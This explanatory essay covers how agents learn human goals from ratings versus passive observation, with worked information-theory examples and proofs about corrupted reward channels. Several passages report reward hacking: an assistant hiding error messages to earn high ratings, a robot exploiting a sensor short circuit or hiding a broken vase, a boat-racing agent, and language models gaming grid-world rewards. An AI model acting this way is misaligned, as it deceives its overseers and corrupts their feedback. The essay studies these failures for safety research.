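# What passive observation adds beyond reward when an agent learns a human's goals

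## Two ways to learn what someone wants

Reward learning is the part of machine learning concerned with agents whose designers cannot specify the goal beforehand, so the agent has to infer it from people. It can use two broad kinds of evidence. People can evaluate what the agent does, with a score, a button or a choice between two attempts. The agent can also learn from things that nobody offered as an evaluation, such as how people spend their time and the condition in which they leave their surroundings. Evaluations take up people's time, while a machine with a camera or a large library of text can gather the second kind of evidence with little human effort, so it matters how much that evidence adds.

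Suppose a household robot's owner occasionally presses a thumbs-up button after the robot does something she likes. The robot also observes the house all day. It sees that the shoes are in a row by the door, that the vase is unbroken, and that the owner always walks around the rug. It also sees her look at the kitchen floor, with her thumb above the button, as she decides whether to press.

A *state* is a description of the world at one moment (robot in the hall, vase whole, floor dirty), and an *action* is something the robot can do there. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A *reward function* assigns numbers to states or outcomes, and a reinforcement learner looks for the policy that collects the highest total reward. The owner's *goal* is the reward function that scores states by how much she wants them. Her thumbs-up is an *evaluative signal*,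 and she is the *rater* when she gives it. Everything else the robot sees is *side observation*.

### Fitting a reward to ratings

A reinforcement learner may need thousands of hours of practice, and no one will rate its behaviour for that long. The usual remedy is a *reward model*, a network that learns from a modest number of ratings to predict how a person would rate further behaviour. Its predictions then serve as the reward during training. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. The agent trained on the reward model's current predictions while contractors compared new clips, and their answers were used to train the model further. Feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions was enough for it to learn most of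 the Atari games and simulated robot tasks they tried.

To turn choices into numbers they used the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If $\hat r(\sigma)$ is the total reward that the model assigns to clip $\sigma$, the predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \hat r(\sigma^1)}{\exp \hat r(\sigma^1) + \exp \hat r(\sigma^2)}.$$

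The predicted probability depends only on the difference between the two totals. Equal totals give each option a 50% chance of being chosen, while a lead of one unit gives the higher-scoring option a 73% chance and a lead of three gives it 95%. Chess ratings convert a gap in points into a chance of winning in the same way. Training adjusts the network to match its probabilities to the recorded choices as closely as possible by minimising the cross-entropy, which is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the actual answers.

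Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the contractor answers at random, because people make mistakes at some constant rate even when the choice is obvious. This caps the predicted probability of either choice at 95%. The correction is small, but it already treats a rating as dependent on the rater as well as on the behaviour.

This approach is still in use. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining followed by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as the dominant way to build general AI assistants. *PrefMoE* (2026), a method for handling unreliable preference data, starts from the same formula and loss.

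In principle, ratings could be all an agent needs. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates a theorem that if a rater sees everything and chooses as the formula assumes, unlimited comparisons determine the total reward of every possible course of events up to an added constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best. Watching can therefore add something only if at least one of these conditions fails. In the house, all of them fail, because the owner rarely gives ratings, can't see behind the sofa, and rates differently depending on her mood.

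### Reading a goal off behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) is the problem of finding the reward function that observed behaviour serves, the reverse of the usual problem of finding behaviour that serves a given reward. Stuart Russell posed it in 1998. Ng and Russell gave three algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) and noted that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A robot that uses IRL to learn a person's goals is not meant to adopt the reward it finds as its own. If its owner heads for the coffee machine every morning, the robot should learn that she wants coffee, not start wanting coffee itself.

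The early formulation took the observed behaviour to be optimal, which nobody's is. Later work mostly assumes *noisy rationality* (also called Boltzmann rationality): people tend to pick better options, and the worse an option is, the less often they pick it. If $C$ is the set of options and $r(c)$ the reward of whatever option $c$ leads to, then

$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}.$$

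The number $\beta$ measures how reliable the person is. At zero she chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows she gets closer to always taking the best option. The robot can apply Bayes' rule, multiplying its prior belief in each candidate reward function by the probability of the observed choice under that function.

In the rug example, the robot starts with two equally likely hypotheses. Either the owner wants to spare the rug, so going round is better by one unit, or she only wants to save steps, so crossing is better by one unit. The robot sees her go round. With $\beta = 1$, that choice has probability 73% under the first hypothesis and 27% under the second, so the robot's belief that she cares about the rug rises from 50% to 73%. A second detour raises it to 88%. With $\beta = 3$, a single detour would have raised it to 95%, so the conclusion depends a good deal on $\beta$, which the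 robot did not observe.

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with more options and a reliability setting. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) builds a general scheme on it. The scheme treats a comparison, a demonstration, a press of the off switch, a thumbs-up and even the present state of a house as choices that a person made, more or less rationally, from some set of options. To interpret any of them, the robot needs the set of options and a rule connecting each option to an outcome. It can then combine different kinds of evidence by multiplying their probabilities, provided they are independent given the reward function.

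If Jeon and colleagues are right, a robot can use the same kind of inference to learn from ratings and from watching, but watching requires more guesswork. The options are on record when a contractor compares two clips, but when the owner walks round the rug, the robot has to guess which other paths she might have taken. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can produce a worse estimate of the reward. The noise term is also crude. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that it describes a person's failure to maximise reward but not how she learns, so if she is still finding out what she likes, the model needs a separate assumption about how fast she finds out.

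### What makes observation passive

An owner who knows that the robot is learning may change what she does. The standard formalism for this is the *assistance game*, which *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced, although a 2014 paper by Fern and others had already studied helpers that do not know the goal. Human and robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter $\theta$ that only the human knows. The robot starts with a probability distribution over $\theta$ and observes the human's actions, but the human does not have to provide ratings. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) uses a compact version in which the human's policy maps a private preference to an action, and the assistant's policy maps the action it observed to an action of its own.

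Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a toy example to show why teaching matters. A human first makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. A robot then makes either ninety of one kind or fifty of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the human and a staple 0.51. A human who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that began with every preference equally likely learns from this only that staples are worth more than paperclips. Its best guess is that they are worth three times as much, so it makes ninety staples, worth 45.9. If the human had instead made one of each, giving up 0.02, a robot that took this as a sign of near-indifference would have made fifty of each, worth 50.

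A robot observes *passively* when it watches the human who makes two staples. She is going about her life, not trying to teach, and the robot cannot choose what it sees, ask a question, or set up a situation to find out what she would do. This is the less informative arrangement, and an agent has to recognise when it is in it. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that, in any game with a shared payoff, the pair does worse when the robot wrongly assumes the human is teaching than when she is teaching and the robot takes her behaviour at face value.

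### What there is to watch, and what it can add

The robot can watch the world, the person's behaviour or the rater. The rug example involved watching behaviour. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of watching the world. A robot arrives in a room where a woman named Alice has been living. She tells it to go to the purple door but forgets to mention the intact vase in the way. For each candidate reward function, the robot adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that could have led to the room's current state. If Alice did not mind breaking vases, many possible pasts would have ended with the vase broken, so an intact vase is evidence that she does mind. The carpet gives almost no evidence of her preferences, since the room would look the same whether or not she liked walking on it. The robot needs to know how the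 room works to separate what Alice caused from what would have happened anyway.

Watching the rater means observing her while she decides on a rating. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, start from the fact that people scowl at robot vacuums without meaning to tell them anything. They filmed 17 people watching a simulated taxi pick up passengers and run into obstacles. The viewers' pay depended on the taxi's earnings, and nobody asked them to teach it. Six of the researchers then watched the recorded faces alongside a disguised version of the game and tried to rank three kinds of event by reward. Five did better than chance, but only one by a statistically significant margin, so the faces carry information about reward, but it is hard to read. A scowl is a borderline case of side observation because the person is reacting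 to the robot's behaviour but not giving a rating.

These observations can help in three ways. Most obviously, they are *evidence about the goal*. The unbroken vase and the detour around the rug both tell the agent something about what the owner wants, and may cover things she has never pressed the button for.

Observations can also be evidence about how the ratings come about. According to studies that Jeon and colleagues cite, people reward an agent for doing better than they expected, so a thumbs-up from an owner with low expectations means less than it seems to. What the rater can see matters even more. In an example from Lang and colleagues, a software assistant can send error messages where the user will not find them. The user sees a clean log, assumes the installation succeeded and rates it highly. Ordinary RLHF then favours hiding errors. With accurate information about what the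 user saw and what she believed as a result, the training system can sometimes infer her real preferences. In other cases, the remaining ambiguity can be large enough to allow arbitrarily high *regret*, meaning reward lost compared with an agent that knew the goal from the start. A robot that knows its owner never looks behind the sofa can give less weight to her praise for a tidy room, but it could also use that knowledge to hide a broken vase there.

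Finally, observation can supply *concepts that let a few ratings generalise*. If a robot smashes a blue vase and gets no thumbs-up, the reason could be that blue objects matter, that noise is bad, or that people mind losing fragile things they chose. A robot that has seen a lot of human life may already have something like the last idea, and one rating can then settle many cases. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) raised this possibility in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a research agenda for training agents on learned rewards. Agents that are competent at broad real-world tasks might have had to learn about cooperation, fairness and other minds, and conveying a goal in those terms could take far less feedback than starting from nothing. They also noted that existing video and prose contain a lot of information about human intentions, nearly all of it without labels that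 could serve as rewards.

The whole agenda depends on the stated assumption that an agent can learn a user's intentions accurately enough. This assumption is based on the everyday observation that working out what other people want is "easy enough that most humans can do it".

This claim holds up well for humans. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, which models how people predict one another's emotions, builds on earlier findings that observers can revise their view of someone's mind after seeing a single action. Small children do something similar. In *The Child as Econometrician*, Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2014) reanalysed an experiment in which three- and four-year-olds watched a squirrel puppet take five red discs out of a box of toys. When the box held only red discs, the children later offered the squirrel a disc 0.96 times out of two on average.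 When only 18% of the toys were discs, they did so 1.67 times, as if they had reasoned that the squirrel had gone to some trouble to get them. A model that combines noisy rationality with Bayes' rule, as in the rug example, closely reproduces this pattern.

The squirrel's options, however, lay in a box in plain view, and the children brought human tastes to the task. Those tastes can mislead as well as help. In another experiment that Lucas and colleagues discuss, an adult showed delight at raw broccoli and disgust at crackers, then asked for some food. Broccoli made up only 12.5% of the offers from 14-month-olds, but 69% of those from 18-month-olds. Lucas and colleagues suggest that the older children had seen more evidence that people want different things. A machine may lack the human starting point, and Leike and colleagues cautioned that an agent without human habits of generalisation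 might need more than a lot of labelled data.

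## How much a rating tells and how much watching tells

Information theory measures what an agent learns from an observation by how much its uncertainty falls. The unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. Ratings already reduce a robot's uncertainty about its owner's goal. The information that watching adds is the uncertainty left after the ratings alone, minus the average uncertainty left after the ratings and the side observations together.

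Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, give the standard definitions. The *entropy* of the goal $G$, which measures uncertainty about it, is

$$H(G) = -\sum_g P(g)\log_2 P(g).$$

If $R$ stands for the ratings and $O$ for the side observations, the *conditional mutual information* between goal and observations, given the ratings, is

$$I(G;O \mid R) = H(G \mid R) - H(G \mid R, O).$$

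The information that observations add about the goal beyond the ratings, $I(G;O \mid R)$, is zero when the ratings already provide everything the observations could reveal about it. By the chain rule, the two sources together provide $I(G;R) + I(G;O \mid R)$ of information about the goal.

### Sixteen possible goals

Suppose the owner's living room has eight shelves with two objects on each, and she treasures exactly one of the sixteen. Her goal is to keep that object safe. At first, the robot considers each object equally likely to be the treasured one, so its uncertainty is $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits, and four well-chosen yes/no questions would identify the object.

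Before a party, the robot packs eight of the objects away, and the owner presses the thumbs-up if hers is among them. Either answer leaves eight candidates, so the rating gives 1 bit. No yes/no rating can give more, and many give much less. If the robot packs away fifteen objects, she will almost certainly press the button, which rules out one object and is worth only 0.09 bits. Once in sixteen times she will not press it, and the robot learns the answer outright. The average is 0.34 bits. In general, a rating that is positive with probability $p$ carries at most

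$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. That comes to about 0.29 bits when success is 95% likely and about 0.01 when it is 1 in 1,000. Pass/fail ratings are least informative when an agent is already very good at its task or still very bad at it.

Now suppose the robot gets no rating but watches the owner prepare for the party herself. She has time to clear one shelf. If she always clears the one with her treasured object, her choice among eight shelves gives the robot 3 bits, the most a choice among eight options can give, and leaves two candidate objects.

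How much of this is new to the robot depends on what she rated. If the robot had earlier packed away everything on the top four shelves, it already knew from her rating which half of the shelves to consider, and watching adds only 2 bits. If it had packed away one object from each shelf, it knew from her rating which member of each pair to consider. Watching then adds the full 3 bits, and the robot can identify the object.

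An observation can also be more informative with a rating than without one. Suppose a robot is learning whether its owner minds it crossing the rug, and starts at 50%. It crosses. If she is looking, she presses the thumbs-up exactly when she doesn't mind. If she is reading her phone, which she does half the time, she presses it or not at random. A robot that sees only the button gets 0.19 bits. A robot that also sees where she is looking gets 0.5 bits, because it can ignore the button when she is reading. Seeing her gaze therefore adds 0.31 bits, even though her gaze alone carries no information about whether she minds.

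More detailed ratings can carry more information. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026), a paper on training language models with written lessons instead of scores, gives a maximum of 3.3 bits for a score from one to ten and about 17,600 bits for a text of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). These maximums depend only on how many different messages the rater could send. Even a very long letter from the owner could not give the robot more than 4 bits about which object she treasures, because that is all the robot has left to learn about it.

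### What noise costs

So far the owner has made no mistakes. Now suppose she is noisily rational, and clearing the right shelf is worth one unit more to her than clearing any of the other seven. With the reliability setting $\beta = 1$, she picks the right shelf with probability $e/(e+7)$, or 28%, and each wrong one with probability 10%.

The robot sees the owner clear the third shelf. She had a 28% chance of clearing it if she treasures either of the two objects there, and a 10% chance if she treasures any of the other fourteen. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she treasures a given object rises from 6% to 14% for each object on the third shelf and falls to 5% for each of the others. An observation like this gives 0.12 bits of information on average, compared with 3 bits if the owner were perfectly reliable.

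Noise has less effect on a choice between two options. The table compares her choice of shelf with a rating in which she picks the better of two ways of packing, which again differ by one unit.

| Bits about the goal | No mistakes | $\beta = 3$ | $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating: choice between two | 1 | 0.72 | 0.16 |
| Watching: choice among eight | 3 | 1.45 | 0.12 |

The robot learns more from watching if the owner is reliable, and slightly more from the rating if she is not. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found the same reversal in simulated grid worlds where a person's goal was a set of values for four colours of tile. Demonstrations, in which the person shows how to do the task, gave more information than comparisons at high $\beta$ and less at low $\beta$. A person who chooses almost at random from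 a large set will often pick an option that reveals little about the goal, whereas a comparison can leave those options out. But the robot in these simulations picked the most informative comparison it could find, and a robot would learn less from ratings of whatever it happens to be doing.

A robot also has to know how noisy its owner's choices are. Suppose $\beta$ is really 1 and the robot assumes it is 3. The robot becomes 74% confident that her object is on the shelf she cleared, but it is right only 28% of the time. The logarithm of the probability it gives to the truth is, on average, 0.55 bits lower than if it had never watched. Mutual information is never negative, but this guarantees that watching does no harm on average only when the agent has the right model of the person.

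Ghosal and colleagues prove that when someone makes a suboptimal choice, the probability of that choice under her true goal shrinks exponentially as the assumed $\beta$ grows. They recommend guessing a low $\beta$ when in doubt. In their study of seven people, slippery controls made demonstrations difficult. Estimating $\beta$ from each person's data led to better inferences from the demonstrations than assuming a value of 1. Estimating it made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly.

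Systematic errors raise the same problem. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people who were short-sighted, over-optimistic or biased in other ways. A robot that treated such people as merely noisy sometimes reached conclusions worse than its prior, but with the right model of the bias it could learn more from them than from perfectly rational people. In one example, a rational driver merges and stays in lane whether or not she likes speed, while a short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake, which reveals her preference. In small random environments with 64 possible reward functions, all but one of the kinds of irrationality tested had some setting from which the robot learned more than it did from perfect rationality, given enough data.

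In the living room, noise in the owner's choices can only make the robot's learning harder, because the possible goals differ only in which shelf is best. If they also differed in how much the object mattered, noise could help the robot learn this, since a noisy owner would make fewer mistakes when the object mattered more, while a perfectly rational owner would clear the same shelf however much it mattered.

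### Ratings and behaviour as choices

Both rows of the table use the same formula with different numbers of options, as in the *reward-rational choice* scheme of Jeon and colleagues. The table below applies the scheme to six kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What the person could have chosen | What the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Either of two clips | The behaviour in that clip |
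| Demonstration | Any way of doing the task | The robot doing it that way |
| Correction | Any push on the robot's arm | The planned movement, bent smoothly to fit the push |
| Off switch | Press it or leave it | Stopping now, or carrying on as planned |
| Reward or punishment | One or the other | What the robot did, or what the person had expected |
| State of a room | Any state it could be in | The past behaviour that could have led to it |

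The number of options limits how much information a choice can convey, and a demonstrator has far more options than a person choosing between two clips.

Jeon and colleagues add that people also choose which kind of feedback to give. Someone who hits the off switch could have pushed the robot's arm instead, which suggests that stopping was better than any small correction. A robot that doesn't consider the other feedback the person could have given misses this.

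A robot can use the same formula to work out which kind of feedback would give it the most information. In a noise-free simulation, Jeon and colleagues had a robot learn how much a person valued different colours in a set of grid worlds. Demonstrations narrowed the possibilities quickly but then added little, while comparisons were slower but eventually more precise. A robot that could ask for either ended with less regret than one limited to demonstrations, and reached that level in fewer rounds than one limited to comparisons.

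*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) proves that, if the human is noisily rational, collecting demonstrations before choosing comparison questions gives at least as much information as the reverse order. This is because the robot can use what it has already seen to tailor its questions, but not the demonstrations.

Besides providing information directly, watching can also make later ratings of the robot's own behaviour more informative. After watching a reliable owner clear the third shelf, the robot can pack away one of the two objects from it and get a full bit from whether she gives a thumbs-up. If it had packed away the same object without watching her first, it would have got 0.34 bits from her response.

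### Bits per episode and bits per token

Language models learn from both kinds of evidence on a huge scale. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the next token in text, which is passive observation of what people have written. Developers then often train it further with reinforcement learning, which gives a reward at the end of each attempt at a task. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compared how much information the two provide.

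Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. A model that has learned a lot can predict much of the text, so each new token gives it about 3 bits. A pass/fail reward gives at most 1 bit per attempt, and an attempt at a hard reasoning problem can take more than 10,000 tokens. Ord guessed that an attempt at the longest tasks of 2025 took a million. Reinforcement learning therefore provides somewhere between a thousandth and a millionth as much information per token processed as pretraining.

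The gap is even wider for a model that is rarely right. If a model answers correctly with probability $p$, being told the right answer gives it $-\log_2 p$ bits, while being told whether its own answer was right gives it $h(p)$ bits. When $p$ is 1 in 100,000, the right answer provides 16.6 bits and the rating provides 0.0002. When $p$ is 50%, both provide 1 bit. The robot in the living room would get 4 bits from hearing which object the owner treasures and 0.34 bits from hearing whether its first guess was correct.

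Given all this, reinforcement learning works surprisingly well. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) took a language model with about seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour, and trained only 13 new ones, which fit in 26 bytes. Reinforcement learning with right/wrong rewards raised the model's score on school-level maths problems from 76% to 91%. Training the same number of parameters to imitate worked solutions raised it to 83%.

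Morris and colleagues suggest that rewards carry few bits but separate what matters from what doesn't. If a model makes several fresh attempts at each problem, features that help will tend to appear in the successful ones, while irrelevant differences average out. A worked solution contains many more bits but doesn't show which ones matter, so the learner has to absorb the phrasing along with the method. A robot that watches its owner faces the same difficulty. When she walks round the rug at nine in the morning, humming and wearing slippers, nothing shows the robot that the detour is the part that served a goal.

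The model's starting point also matters. Morris and colleagues theorize that the model already had the knowledge it needed and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer answers. A few bits are enough to choose between abilities a model already has, but they could not teach it a language from nothing. Pretraining also raises the success rate from near zero to a level where pass/fail rewards carry a useful amount of information. On this account, reinforcement learning is efficient largely because so much passive learning came before it.

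These results are limited to maths, where a program can check the answer against a known solution. Human raters are less dependable. At $\beta = 1$, a rater's choice between two options that differ by one unit of reward gives about a sixth of a bit of information.

### How many of the bits concern the goal

Ord also warns that the figures are upper bounds, and that much of the text on the internet, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment, has very little value to a user. This warning matters even more when an agent is learning what one person wants. A day of video from the living room can contain billions of bits, but it can provide at most 4 bits of information about which object the owner treasures.

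Lu and colleagues cite a remark by the decision theorist Ronald Howard that if losing all your money on the stock market and having whale steak for supper are equally likely, news of either carries the same information. They also cite a "noisy TV" experiment, in which complex but irrelevant patterns captured a curious agent's attention and kept it from learning anything useful. They advise choosing a *learning target* that takes few bits to learn and is enough for acting well. If the household robot can only clear whole shelves, its target is the right shelf, which takes 3 bits. A fourth bit would identify which object on that shelf she treasures, but it wouldn't change what the robot does.

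Ignoring everything except the reward also wastes information. Many reinforcement learners keep only what helps them predict future reward, and Lu and colleagues tested how much this slows learning. In their simulation, each action produced a reward and other yes/no outcomes, all of which depended on the same unknown quantities. An agent that also learned from the other outcomes found good actions much faster, but using $k$ times as many outcomes did not make it $k$ times faster. The simulation favoured side observation because every extra outcome was relevant by design.

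A large amount of text can provide little information about what a particular owner treasures. Suppose a model has learned from ten trillion tokens at 3 bits each, roughly Ord's figures for GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Suppose also that it has correctly learned that half of all owners treasure the family photograph and that the rest are evenly divided among the other fifteen objects. Its uncertainty about a new owner is then 2.95 bits instead of 4, so thirty trillion bits of text have provided about one bit about what she treasures. A robot without that background could have learned three times as much by watching a reliable owner clear a single shelf. But the text provides its one bit about every new owner before she has rated anything, and it is relevant to many other questions about what people want.

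## Proofs that a second source of evidence can expose a false reward

A robot can average out a noisily rational rater's random mistakes by collecting more ratings, but this doesn't work for a fault that recurs in the same place. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) imagine a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reward every time. They prove that reward alone cannot reveal such a fault, but that evidence gathered elsewhere sometimes can.

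### Observed and true reward

The model gives every state $s$ two rewards between 0 and 1. The *true reward* $\dot R(s)$ is what the designers want the agent to maximise, and the *observed reward* $\hat R(s)$ is what reaches the agent. A *corruption function* $C_s$, which can differ from state to state, turns one into the other:

$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s)).$$

$C_s$ changes nothing in most rooms, but in the shower it turns every value into 1. The model applies whatever the cause of the change, so it covers software bugs, deceived raters and badly chosen scores as well as short circuits. One example is an agent in a boat-racing game that scored highly by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets while losing every race.

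Language models can show the same gap. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested several in small text-based grid worlds. On a tomato-watering task, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini averaged 13.3 points of observed reward but only 3.4 of true reward. The prompt did not state the goal, so confusion may explain part of the gap. But the gap widened when Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models on the observed reward.

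Everitt and colleagues measure failure by regret, counted in true reward. Their first theorem supposes that any true reward function and any corruption function are possible. Every policy $\pi$ then has a worst-case regret at least half as large as that of the worst policy there is:

$$\max_\mu \mathrm{Reg}(\mu,\pi) \;\ge\; \tfrac12 \max_{\pi'}\max_\mu \mathrm{Reg}(\mu,\pi'),$$

where $\mu$ ranges over the possible worlds.

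The proof pairs each world with a mirror world, where a state with true reward $r$ has true reward $1-r$ instead. The mirror world's corruption function first undoes this swap and then distorts the reward as in the original world. The agent therefore observes the same rewards in both worlds and behaves the same way. Over $t$ steps, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to $t$, so any increase in one total lowers the other by the same amount.

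Take the world with the widest gap between the best possible total, $M$, and the worst, $m$. If the agent collects $G$ there, its regret is $M-G$. In the mirror world it collects $t-G$ while the best possible total is $t-m$, so its regret is $G-m$. The two regrets add up to $M-m$, which is the most that any policy can lose, so at least one of them must be half of that or more.

This means that the robot is no safer avoiding the shower than standing in it. If it bakes cakes instead, it could be in a world where the reward for cakes is false and the reward in the shower is real, and it cannot observe anything that would rule this out.

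### Why treating reward as evidence is not enough

The theorem is unsurprising, because observed reward has no connection with true reward if every kind of corruption is possible. Everitt and colleagues therefore make the problem much easier by assuming that at most $q$ states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that good states are common, meaning that at least half of the states that might be corrupt have a true reward of at least one half.

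They also consider a more careful agent. An ordinary reinforcement learner maximises observed reward, so it heads for the shower. The careful agent treats observed reward only as evidence about true reward, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and maximises the true reward it expects, so it has no incentive to fool its own sensor. Yet in the worst case, both agents' average regret per step approaches $1 - 1/n$, where $n$ is the number of states that might be corrupt, so they lose nearly everything when $n$ is large.

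Suppose there are ten rooms with observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and the robot knows that at most two are false. After exploring, it settles in the room it thinks best, say the one with an observed reward of 1. But the true reward there could be 0.1, while the room with an observed reward of 0.1 is really worth 1. Only two observed rewards would then be false, and the robot would observe the same rewards either way, so it would stay where it is and lose 0.9 per step forever. With a hundred rooms, it could lose 0.99 per step.

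This is a worst case, and a robot with accurate prior beliefs could still do well on average. But false rewards are unlikely to be independent of what the agent prefers. In the shower and the boat race, the corrupt states are the ones that attract the agent.

The careful agent doesn't know how observed and true reward are related, and it cannot learn this from experience because it never sees the true reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) makes the same point about agents that infer a goal from any data a user provides. The designer has to specify how likely each piece of data is under each goal. The usual choice, noisy rationality, describes how a person pursues a goal, but it doesn't describe data that the agent has tampered with.

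Some methods for limiting the harm from a false reward need no second source of evidence. Everitt and colleagues study *quantilisation*, in which the agent picks at random among all states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold. If at most one state in a thousand is corrupt, and their other simplifying assumptions hold, the agent's regret is at most 0.06 per step. They also tested quantilisation on a grid with four good tiles and one tile with a false reward. An ordinary learner averaged 0.92 in observed reward and 0.01 in true reward, while quantilising agents averaged between 0.67 and 0.77 in true reward, with large differences between runs.

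*Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019) instead assumes that true reward changes gradually between neighbouring states, so a sudden jump indicates a false reward. In one of the paper's grids, two corners showed 11 when their neighbours showed 6 or 7. An ordinary learner went to a false corner and earned a total true reward of 48. An agent that flagged the jumps earned the full 64, but needed 1.8 times as much practice as a learner that saw the true rewards. The designer has to supply the measure of distance between states, and the method would miss a reward that is false over a wide, smooth region.

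### Checking one room from another

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state. Everitt and colleagues call such states self-observing. For example, if standing in a shower gives the agent a false reward, no other state provides evidence that the reward is false.

*Decoupled feedback* removes this restriction. In state $s$, the agent receives a reading $\hat R_s(s')$ of the reward of some state $s'$, which may differ from $s$. The reading can be blank, since not every state can be assessed from everywhere.

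An example with two states, a kitchen and a shower, shows the difference. Each state has a true reward of 0 or 1, and the robot knows that at most one state is corrupt. With ordinary reward, it observes 0 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower. With decoupled feedback, it gets readings for both states in each place. Suppose both sets of readings give 0 for the kitchen and 1 for the shower. The table shows which states would have to be corrupt under each possible reward function.

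| True reward (kitchen, shower) | Corrupt states, given ordinary reward | Corrupt states, given decoupled feedback |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Shower | Both |
| (0, 1) | Neither | Neither |
| (1, 0) | Both | Both |
| (1, 1) | Kitchen | Both |

The robot can rule out every row that would require two corrupt states. Ordinary reward leaves three possibilities, (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), while decoupled feedback leaves only (0, 1). If the robot considered those three possibilities equally likely, the extra readings would give it about 1.6 bits of information.

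Here the readings agree, so the shower really is worth 1. If its reward came from a short circuit, the kitchen would give a reading of 0 for the shower and the shower itself would give 1. The robot would then know that one of the two states is corrupt, but not which. If at most one of the three states is corrupt, the two readings that match must be right, so a reading from the hall would show which one is corrupt.

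The general theorem requires that the agent can observe the reward of each state $s'$ either from at least one state known to be safe, such as the laboratory, or from more than $2q$ states, where $q$ is the largest number of states that could be corrupt. If $q = 2$, five observations are enough, because at most two are false and the three or more true ones agree, so a majority vote gives the true reward. Under this condition, the agent learns the whole true reward function in a finite expected time, and the careful Bayesian agent's average regret then falls to zero.

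The finite time can be very long because the proof has the agent wander at random until it has seen every state from every possible vantage point. For ten states, four actions and an expected journey of five steps between the farthest states, the upper bound is about 21 billion steps. The actual time may be shorter, but the theorem shows only that the agent can learn the true reward in finite time.

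### Watching, stories and careful evaluations

Ordinary reward fails the condition unless there is no corruption at all, since each state has only itself as an observer. Everitt and colleagues discuss three alternatives that do better:

- **Watching a supervisor.** When someone who knows the goal chooses one action over another, the robot learns how the states these actions lead to compare in value, more than what the current state is worth.
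- **Stories.** News reports, novels and films describe how people value all sorts of events, and a robot can hear about the shower almost anywhere.
- **Occasional careful evaluations.** A supervisor can assess any situation while the robot is safely back in the laboratory.

They judge stories and careful evaluations safest. Stories can satisfy the majority condition because they are available in many places, and laboratory evaluations can satisfy the safe-state condition. Watching a supervisor is a borderline case, because her actions mostly reveal the value of states within a few steps of the robot. Combining sources should be safer still. They point out that people learn values from pleasure and pain, from watching others, from stories and from their parents' judgements.

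Only the first two of these are passive observation. A careful evaluation is still a rating, though of a situation the robot is not in. In the theorem, it helps that the robot can get evidence about the shower while outside it, whether or not anyone meant that evidence as an evaluation.

Everitt and colleagues also construct a case in which watching fails. There are two rooms, and whenever the robot lets its owner influence where they go from the second room, its camera shows her trying to stay. She may want to stay and succeed half the time, or the camera may be faulty in that room and she may be trying to leave, also succeeding half the time. Both explanations predict the same images and the same movements. The camera works in the first room, but nothing she does there affects where they go, so the robot learns nothing about her preference. If it considers faults unlikely, it settles in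 the second room, which may be the one she dislikes. Such a trap is much harder to contrive than a short circuit in a shower, and Everitt and colleagues say that agents that learn by watching may be less vulnerable for that reason.

The positive result assumes that information about a state can be corrupted in one place but accurate in another, which suits faulty sensors. A short circuit affects what the robot perceives in the shower, but not what it hears about the shower while in the kitchen. An owner who overrates rooms that merely look tidy, however, will do so wherever the robot asks her, and a majority vote will confirm her mistake. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that people who act irrationally or misjudge situations call for different assumptions. They also assume that the robot always knows which state it is in and cannot alter the pattern of corruption, for example by tampering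 with more sensors.

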